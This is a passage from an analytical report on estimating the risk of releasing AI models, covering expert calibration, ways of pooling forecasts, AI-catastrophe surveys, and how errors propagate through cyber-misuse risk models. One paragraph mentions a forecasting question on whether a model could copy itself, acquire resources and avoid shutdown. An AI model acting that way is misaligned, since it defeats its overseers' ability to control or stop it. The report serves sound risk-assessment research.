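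*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed roughly 5,000 ranges from the older part of Cooke's database and found that overconfidence differed significantly among studies, experts and questions. It also depends on how the analyst asks. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes an experiment in which experts first gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, and then said how confident they were in the range. Ranges at 80% confidence then contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so.

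### Converting hit rates into error factors

An analyst can use a hit rate to correct a stated error factor. Assume, as in the earlier calculations, that errors are lognormal and that the estimates are right on average. A range that catches the truth only half the time extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, instead of the 1.645 of a true 90% range. The experts' ranges must therefore be 1.645 / 0.674, or 2.44, times as wide on a logarithmic scale, and multiplying a logarithm by 2.44 means raising the original number to that power:

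true error factor = (stated error factor)^2.44

| Share of 90% ranges that contain the truth | Power | Stated factor 2 becomes | Stated factor 3 becomes | Stated factor 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 3 | 6 | 39 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 4 | 9 | 90 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5 | 15 | 275 |

In the example at the start of this section, the experts' factor of 3 becomes about 15 if their ranges contain the true value half the time. The chance that release does more harm than good rises from 0.8% to 16%. The mean harm rises to $3.8 billion, so the $5 billion benefit of release still exceeds it, but by only $1.2 billion.

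The right-hand column is less reliable than the others. An expert who states a range of a factor of 10 in each direction has probably thought about being wrong, and may be better calibrated than one who states a factor of 2. The correction also doesn't work for large probabilities, because if an expert estimates a probability at 10%, the true value can't be 275 times higher.

The lognormal assumption could also mislead in either direction, because a hit rate doesn't measure how far the misses fall outside the range. The table exaggerates the correction if most misses are narrow, and understates the worst errors if a few are enormous. There is some evidence of enormous errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 expert forecasts and found that the average percentage error never stabilized as he added more forecasts, because ever larger errors kept appearing. One panel's average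 forecast was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

Percentage errors, however, make large underestimates look small. A forecast a thousand times too high has an error of 99,900%, while one a thousand times too low has an error of only 99.9%. Cooke's very large errors are therefore nearly all overestimates. His measure can't show how often experts put a quantity far too low, which is the error that would make a harmful release look sensible.

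### Combining experts without losing their uncertainty

The correction in the table applies to individual experts. A panel can do much better, provided the analyst combines the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their numbers. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Cooke and colleagues point out that averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and which both experts would reject. Averaging the two distributions spreads the probability from 0 to 11, which fairly describes what the panel knows.

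*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging the ends of the experts' ranges, question by question, produced a combination that failed the 5% test in 18 of the 33 studies. Averaging the experts' distributions with equal weights produced one that failed only in the Great Lakes study. When experts disagree, averaging their distributions widens the combined range, which makes up for much of their individual overconfidence. A developer that has a properly pooled distribution therefore shouldn't also raise its error factor to the power of 2.4.

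Combining experts' distributions also gives a better central estimate than averaging their medians. In a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combination. Averaging medians overestimated the truth more than sixfold in 71 of 569 forecasts, compared with 35 for the combination.

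The case for weighting experts by performance is less clear-cut. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when scored on the same questions that set the weights, but that comparison favours it. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues updated the work.

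Performance weighting beat equal weighting because it gave narrower ranges. In the updated comparison, its average calibration score was 0.43, a little below the 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. An analyst who wants the most informative estimate should therefore prefer performance weighting. An analyst who mainly worries about an unexpected change in the deployment decision has less reason to prefer it, because equal weighting is simpler and its ranges were slightly better calibrated.

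Critics doubt that test questions identify the right experts. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises the dispute. Two of the critics, Bolger and Rowe, argue that questions with known answers mostly reward skill at describing probabilities, so someone who knows little but is suitably vague can outscore a better-informed expert who is too confident. Cooke replies that the weights given to experts are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration wouldn't carry over to the real questions.

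Cooke and colleagues have since shown that some experts are consistently better than others at the test questions. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This doesn't show that the same experts are better at questions nobody can check. An expert's score on a question about next year's malware reports may be a poor guide to their judgement about an attack that has never happened.

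### Chemical plants, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors

Engineers have estimated the risk of rare accidents for decades, often with better data than AI developers have. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, asked 11 teams from different countries to assess the same ammonia storage plant. About ten years later, a second European project, ASSURANCE, asked seven teams to assess another ammonia plant. The teams largely agreed on which accidents mattered, but their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude.

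Nobody knows the true frequencies, but the spread between estimates sets a minimum for the error. If two teams' figures for the same accident differ by a factor of 100, at least one team is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Rae and Alexander point out that experts who disagree can't all be accurate. But Cooke found in 2025 that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed.

The Space Shuttle's flight record can be compared with estimates of its risk. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The engineers' estimate was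 within a factor of two of that rate, while the managers' was too optimistic by a factor of about 1,500. Two losses are too few to fix the true rate precisely, but bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap as large as the managers'.

NASA's managers were responsible for keeping the shuttle flying, and the people who produce an AI company's estimates are in a similar position. An analyst should therefore ask who produced an estimate as well as how wide its range is.

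Expert estimates of reactor risk were closer to the truth. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, which Colson and Cooke describe as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the 2011 Fukushima accident, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The study's figure implies about 0.7 core melts in that time, but three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted five reactor cores. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about four if one counts accidents, or about seven if one counts reactors.

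The comparison is rough because the study examined two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents. Being off by a factor of four to seven is still a good result for an estimate of something so rare. The estimate came from a large study of a machine whose parts engineers could test separately, and no one has anything comparable for an AI-assisted attack.

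### Forecasts of a biology trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recently ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report expert and superforecaster predictions of the results, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected before the results were known.

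The trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Active Site gave them materials but few instructions, and set them three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. All participants could use the internet, but only one of the two groups could also use language models, including some whose biological safeguards had been removed. The models dated from summer 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do, but it is still a fair test of the forecasters.

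The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It asked them what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
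| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the group with language models was too high by a factor of five. Superforecasters were wrong by a factor of three and virologists by nearly eight, with biosecurity experts in between. The virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant, so their ranking is uncertain, but it held in more than 75% of the samples when Parry and colleagues resampled the data.

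The forecasters did worse at predicting the difference that the models make, which is what matters for a release decision. Their median forecasts imply that language models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. In the trial, the rate was 1.4 points lower with the models, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each completed all three tasks, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. An error factor can't describe this mistake, because dividing 15 by any factor never gives zero or a negative number. An analyst who tests only multiples of the estimated marginal risk will therefore miss the possibility that the models add no risk.

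The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave an only slightly lower median of 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the best predictors. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, and their answers moved much closer together.

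A fivefold error about laboratory skill thus changed the median estimate of outbreak risk by a factor of only 1.5. The forecasters did take trial results into account. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, they raised the median from 0.3% to 0.7%, and they raised it to 1.3% if 50% succeeded with the models. They seem to believe that most of the obstacles to a novice causing an outbreak lie outside the laboratory tasks. That belief is reasonable, but the trial didn't test it, so the error in the outbreak forecast could be far larger than the error in the trial forecast.

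### Why short-run accuracy may not carry over

The Active Site forecasters expected too much of AI, but forecasters have often expected too little as well. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' scores on standard tests have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and domain experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute scored the tournament's resolved questions that year, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

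Forecasters have underestimated how well models do in tests and, in the one good trial, overestimated how much that helps a beginner do lab work. An analyst can't correct both errors with a single adjustment. The errors would partly cancel in an estimate that multiplies capability by its practical effect, but analysts shouldn't rely on them to do so.

The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions that had resolved and how worried they were about existential risk. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. He also described a follow-up project in which people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't gave estimates of the risk by 2100 that differed by about 25 percentage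 points. The answer to the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point.

Track records help so little here because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. After a hundred years without one, the evidence favours the second expert by odds of only 2.5 to 1. Forecasts of many different catastrophes would separate good forecasters from bad ones sooner, but only if skill at one kind carries over to the others.

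The reliability of expert judgement also depends on the subject. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where experts understand the local causes well, and that expertise is weakest where there is little history and the causes are obscure. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Experts understand well what causes a toxin to spread in a river. They understand much less well what determines whether a terrorist group will try to use a new model, or whether it will give up if the first attempt fails, and both outcomes depend heavily on behaviour.

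An analyst estimating such a risk has no hit rate to convert into an error factor and has to choose one by analogy. The reactor study had far better evidence and was still off by a factor of four to seven, so 10 looks like the smallest factor worth testing. The chemical plant results are a reason to test 100 as well. For the release with a break-even factor of 5, the flip probability is 12.5% with an error factor of 10 and 28% with 100.

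## How far AI risk estimates disagree

Analysts can compare forecasts of an AI catastrophe with one another, even though nobody can yet check them against the outcome. As with the chemical plant estimates, a 100-fold gap between two groups' forecasts means at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

To see why, call the lower estimate a, the higher one b and the true value t. For a one-off event, t means the probability that someone who used all the available evidence well would give. The lower estimate is too low by a factor of t / a, and the higher one is too high by a factor of b / t. When the two errors are multiplied, t cancels:

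(t / a) × (b / t) = b / a

With a ratio of 100 the errors could be 10 and 10, or 2 and 50, but they can't both be less than 10. In general,

larger error ≥ √(b / a)

The rule also holds when the true value lies outside the range of the two estimates, because the farther estimate is then wrong by a factor larger than the ratio between them. But it applies only if both groups answered the same question, and in surveys of AI risk they often haven't.

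### The main surveys

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked for the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 12% and the median superforecaster 2%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) was 20% among the concerned participants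 and 0.12% among the sceptics. The first estimate is about 167 times the second, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in waves. The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered both catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity and much smaller events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median of the four models' forecasts.

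*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks, collected between September and November 2025. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
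|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills 10% of people | 0.01% | | 2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills 10% of people | | | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills 10% of people | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO models, 2026 | AI kills 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | | | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | | | 20% |
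| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | | 62% | |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or comparable harm | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | | |

Median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people by 2100 range from 2% to 12.3%, a factor of six. By the square-root rule, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of at least about 2.5. The 167-fold gap is between two groups that the institute recruited because they disagreed, so it is a better measure of how wide the debate is than of how much two typical panels differ. Medians also don't show how much people within a group disagree. Among the forecasters who predicted the Active Site trial, the middle half of the answers about a major outbreak spanned a factor of 200.

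These figures cover all AI from all developers, whereas the p in the release rule is the probability that one release adds. Two people whose estimates for AI as a whole differ a hundredfold could agree that a particular release adds almost nothing, or disagree even more about its share of the total risk.

### The LEAP panel and the Delphi study side by side

The Delphi experts gave their highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The LEAP experts gave all AI catastrophes combined a 0.3% chance. If both panels had answered the same question, this 72-fold gap would mean at least one was wrong by a factor of more than 8.

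| | LEAP, ninth wave | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 10% of humanity, about 800 million | More than 1 million |
| Other ways to qualify | None | Over $100 billion of losses, or harm such as the collapse of democracy |
| Scenarios | Slow AI progress, rapid AI progress, or none specified | Current practices continue, or cost-effective safeguards |
| Who rated each risk | AI experts on the panel | 34 to 163 people who claimed expertise in that risk |
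| Published figure | Median | Mean |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.08% slow, 1% rapid, 0.3% unspecified | Up to 21.5% for a single risk, or 12% with safeguards |

The definition of the event probably explains most of the gap. LEAP also asked about smaller events, using the same $100 billion figure as the Delphi study, and its experts gave a median 62% chance of such an event by 2050. If one happens, their median estimate is a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16%, which is close to the Delphi figures. Some disagreement probably remains, because LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths and can have any AI cause, while the Delphi experts gave higher figures to single risks that would need a million deaths or some other very large harm.

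A loss of $100 billion is also less exceptional than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progresses slowly, the median LEAP expert expects these losses to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031, so five years of them would easily total more than $100 billion. An expert who added up such losses and attributed most of them to AI could predict a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster.

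An analyst therefore has to take the probability and the size of the harm from the same event. Multiplying the Delphi study's 21.5% by 800 million deaths would combine the chance of a fairly small catastrophe with the harm from an enormous one. The analyst also shouldn't add the 24 risks together, because they overlap and the study didn't include a question about how likely it was that at least one would happen.

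### Scenario and horizon

Experts' answers also depend on how fast they think AI will improve. The median LEAP expert's estimate was 12.5 times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2030, and five times higher for 2050 and 2100. In the slow scenario, AI only assists human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree on how dangerous AI would be in each scenario could still give very different forecasts if they disagree about which scenario is more likely.

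The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description, not how likely it was, and it corrected its report after readers pointed this out. Weighting the rapid scenario by 23% and the slow one by 77% gives 0.29%, almost exactly the experts' estimate without a scenario. The match is a coincidence, because the calculation treats the 23% as a probability and omits the moderate scenario.

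A developer that gets a yearly figure by dividing a forecast for the century by the number of years can greatly overestimate the risk that forecasters see in next year's release. AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 would be 0.18% a year if the risk were constant, but its forecast for the next twelve months is 0.01%, about 18 times lower. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' estimate as 0.01% by 2030, and their estimate also rises, to 2% by 2100. Dividing would also hide a risk that an open release adds decades later.

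### How the answer format changes small probabilities

In the public survey that accompanied the tournament, several hundred people gave a median probability of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The institute then gave them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI. Karger, the institute's research director, described the result in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris.

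The lower estimate isn't necessarily better. When the institute removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, and people who answered 2% may have meant the same thing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing policy on such estimates.

Experts are probably less sensitive to the format. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee argued that most of the tournament's experts already had carefully thought-out views and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability. As of 2024, though, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with either group. Even an effect half as strong on a logarithmic scale would change an estimate by a factor of nearly 800.

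The evidence that other changes in wording affect experts' answers is better. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers how likely a milestone was by a given year, and asked others by which year the milestone would reach a given probability. A consistent forecaster would treat these as the same question, but the wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a later survey that gave each version to half of its respondents.

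Some differences in how a question is worded should change the answer. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star *could* come up, you might say four in six, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. Two experts with the same evidence could therefore give estimates that differ fourfold, because one counts only the possibilities the evidence supports and the other counts every possibility it doesn't rule out.

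*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20, and suggests that frequencies may work better below 1%. A survey should therefore state each small probability both as a percentage and as a frequency. An analyst could also give half the panel a different format to measure how much of the spread in estimates comes from the format.

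### Who answers

The highest estimates in public debate come from individuals, many of whom work on AI safety or lead AI companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described the alarm when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of extinction at 10%, 20% or more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The median LEAP expert gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least 10% of people.

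People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks, agree to be surveyed about them and offer an estimate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more worried than others, partly because some nominated themselves and each rated only risks in their own field. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, usually about politics or economics, so their record may not carry over to AI risk. The way each group was selected does not show which one is right.

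AIRO avoids human selection but has other problems. All four models at its launch came from OpenAI or Anthropic, two companies whose releases such forecasts might affect. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research, so it can find forecasts that people have already published. The models' estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. By July 2026, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That is a good reason to take AIRO seriously on ordinary questions, but no benchmark can yet score forecasts of catastrophe. Analysts who replace human experts with simulated ones in cyber risk models face the same difficulty.

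### Why argument did not bring the two sides together

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the adversarial collaboration and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics moved only from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group only from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions.

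Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect to change their minds much, but they said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't happen, they would only need to lower their estimate to 0.09% to be consistent.

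The groups disagreed much more about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added very low well-being and large falls in population to the outcomes, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The 167-fold disagreement almost disappeared, but the institute had changed both the period and the event, so the result can't show which change mattered more.

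The two groups' forecasts rested on different assumptions. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. The project had only 22 participants, chosen for their opposing views, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. But a developer shouldn't count on a few more meetings to get its advisers' estimates to agree before a release.

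The tournament produced slightly more agreement. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% between the first private forecasts and the end of the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two medians halved in percentage points, but their ratio fell only from 12 to 8. For a release decision, the ratio determines whether the disagreement is wide enough to change the decision, and the gap in percentage points determines how bad a wrong choice would be.

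### Spread between experts and uncertainty within each

The spread of a panel's best estimates shows how far experts disagree, but not how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty across all the panel's questions, and found that each accounted for roughly half the total variation.

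LEAP's cybercrime forecast shows how disagreement between experts can widen an error factor. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects $70 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. If the error is lognormal, these figures imply a 90% error factor of 2. If disagreement between experts adds an equal amount of variance, the combined factor is 2^√2, or about 2.7. This is only a rough figure, because the two sources of variance may not have been equal for this question in the ninth wave. It also leaves out any error the whole panel shares.

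Disagreement between experts can be separated from each expert's own uncertainty when they estimate quantities such as losses. But an expert who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance has already combined every doubt into that number, so a survey of probabilities shows only how much experts disagree. To find each expert's own uncertainty, the analyst has to break the event into parts, such as the number of attempts and the chance of success, and ask for a range on each.

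### Mean, median and geometric mean

A developer with several estimates must combine them into one probability, and the method it uses can determine the result. For the release with a benefit of $5 billion a year and a potential catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.5%. Suppose five experts put the added yearly probability of catastrophe at 0.02%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 2% and 10%.

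The median of the five estimates is 0.2% and the mean is 2.5%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

| Method | Combined probability | Expected harm per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | $2 billion | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.39% | $3.9 billion | Release |
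| Mean | 2.5% | $25 billion | Withhold |

The mean is right if one of the experts understands the danger correctly and the analyst has no idea which, because expected harm is then the average of what each expert's view implies. Averaging the experts' distributions, which worked well for quantities in Cooke's studies, also gives this mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are judging the same evidence and each is as likely to be too high by a given multiple as too low. The median limits the effect of a careless or strategic answer at either end.

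The disagreement in the adversarial collaboration looks more like the kind that suits the mean. Giving the two groups' medians equal weight, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. But whoever chooses the panel can change the mean a lot. In the five-expert example, removing the most worried person lowers it from 2.5% to 0.6%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the least worried expert said one in a billion instead of 0.02%, it would fall from 0.39% to 0.03%, while the mean would hardly change. The public survey's results are a reason not to assume that an expert who writes "one in a billion" has grounds for so small a number.

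Forecasting research offers limited help in choosing between these estimates. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes how US intelligence funded five university teams from 2011 to 2015 to find the best ways to elicit and combine forecasts. The questions were about events such as who would become president of Russia, so a method that did well on them might do badly with probabilities far below 1%.

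The choice of method can also make surveys look further apart than they are. If a few experts gave very high answers, the Delphi study's means would be well above its medians, as in the example, where the mean is 12 times the median. Saeri and colleagues do report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

Karger advises people who use the tournament's results to try both groups' forecasts and see whether the conclusion changes between, say, 0.3% and 3%. If two groups gave those figures as the added yearly probability in the $5 billion case, the developer would have reason to release the model under the lower estimate and withhold it under the higher one. If the benefit were $50 billion, the break-even probability would be 5%. Both estimates are below that, so the developer could release the model without deciding which group to believe.

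## Carrying errors through a risk model

Few experts can say how much damage a new AI model will add to cybercrime next year. They may have a better idea of how many criminals will try an attack, how often each will try, how often they will succeed and what a success will cost. Analysts therefore often take the earlier formula for expected harm and split its attempts per year into two factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

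Splitting a risk estimate into factors also helps a developer choose safeguards. A model that doubles harm by adding novice attackers needs different safeguards from one that helps skilled criminals break in. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, comparing their factors shows where they disagree.

When a risk model multiplies factors together, small errors in those factors multiply too. If ten factors are each 1.26 times too high, the final estimate is about ten times too high, though a reviewer checking the factors one by one might not object to any of them.

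Multiplying best guesses can produce exactly this kind of error. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value. For a quantity with a long upper tail, that is lower than the mean. The paper uses a standard formula, called PERT, to get the mean from the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

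mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value (the best guess) of 2 and a highest value of 6. The mean is 2.5, or 1.25 times the best guess. Multiplying ten such best guesses gives a product about nine times too low.

### Independent and shared errors

The earlier calculation for two uncertain estimates extends to any number of factors. Suppose each of ten factors has a 90% error factor of 2, with lognormal errors. If the errors are independent, the total has an error factor of 2^√10, or about 9. If they all move together, it is 2^10, or about 1,000. In general, for n factors with error factor f and a correlation of ρ between the errors in each pair,

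total error factor = f^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the release with $5 billion of benefit and $1 billion of median expected harm.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | Error factor of the total | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 171 | 30% |
| 1 | 1,024 | 35% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 is enough to reverse the decision, because it raises the mean harm from $2.4 billion to $5.4 billion.

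Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, finds this assumption rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating correlations takes a lot of work. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and each correlation is another number that experts could get wrong. The workshop paper gives this as a reason to use few factors. An analyst can also run the calculation once with no correlation and once with a strong one, and only needs to estimate the correlations if the decision changes.

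Correlation can make the central estimate wrong too. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 50% of the time. The average pass rate is 70%, and multiplying it five times gives a 17% chance of success. The true average chance is 31%, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly skilled. An analyst can avoid this mistake by asking for the chance of passing each step given success in the steps before it.

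### From one input at a time to all of them

Suppose the $1 billion estimate comes from four inputs with independent errors.

| Input | Estimate | 90% error factor | Expected harm at the top of its range | Share of the uncertainty (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers added by the release | 500 | 4 | $4 billion | 47% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 2 | $2 billion | 12% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2 | $2 billion | 12% |
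| Loss per success | $2 million | 3 | $3 billion | 30% |

The simplest test changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their estimates. No single change in the table raises expected harm above the $5 billion benefit, so the release looks safe. The test is quick, but it misses cases where two inputs are wrong at once.

Changing several inputs together finds those cases. Setting any two inputs to the top of their ranges reverses the decision, except for attempts and chance of success, which together raise harm to only $4 billion. With all four at the top, harm is $48 billion. But this test doesn't show how likely each combination is. The chance that all four inputs exceed their ranges is about one in 160,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if the errors always move together.

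Monte Carlo sampling estimates the probability of each level of harm. A computer draws a value for each of the four inputs from the experts' distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Harm exceeds $5 billion in about 9.5% of draws, so the flip probability is about 9.5%. This result is accurate only if the assumed distributions and correlations are. If the four errors moved together instead of independently, the flip probability would be 25%, and taking more draws from the independent model would not reveal this.

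Global sensitivity measures show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty while all of them vary. The last column of the table gives the simplest one. It takes the square of the logarithm of each error factor and divides it by the sum of the squares. This works for a product of independent lognormal inputs. For more complicated models, analysts can use Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of harm before and after someone learns the true value of an input:

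delta = ½ × average over the input's values of ∫ |f(y) − f(y given the input)| dy

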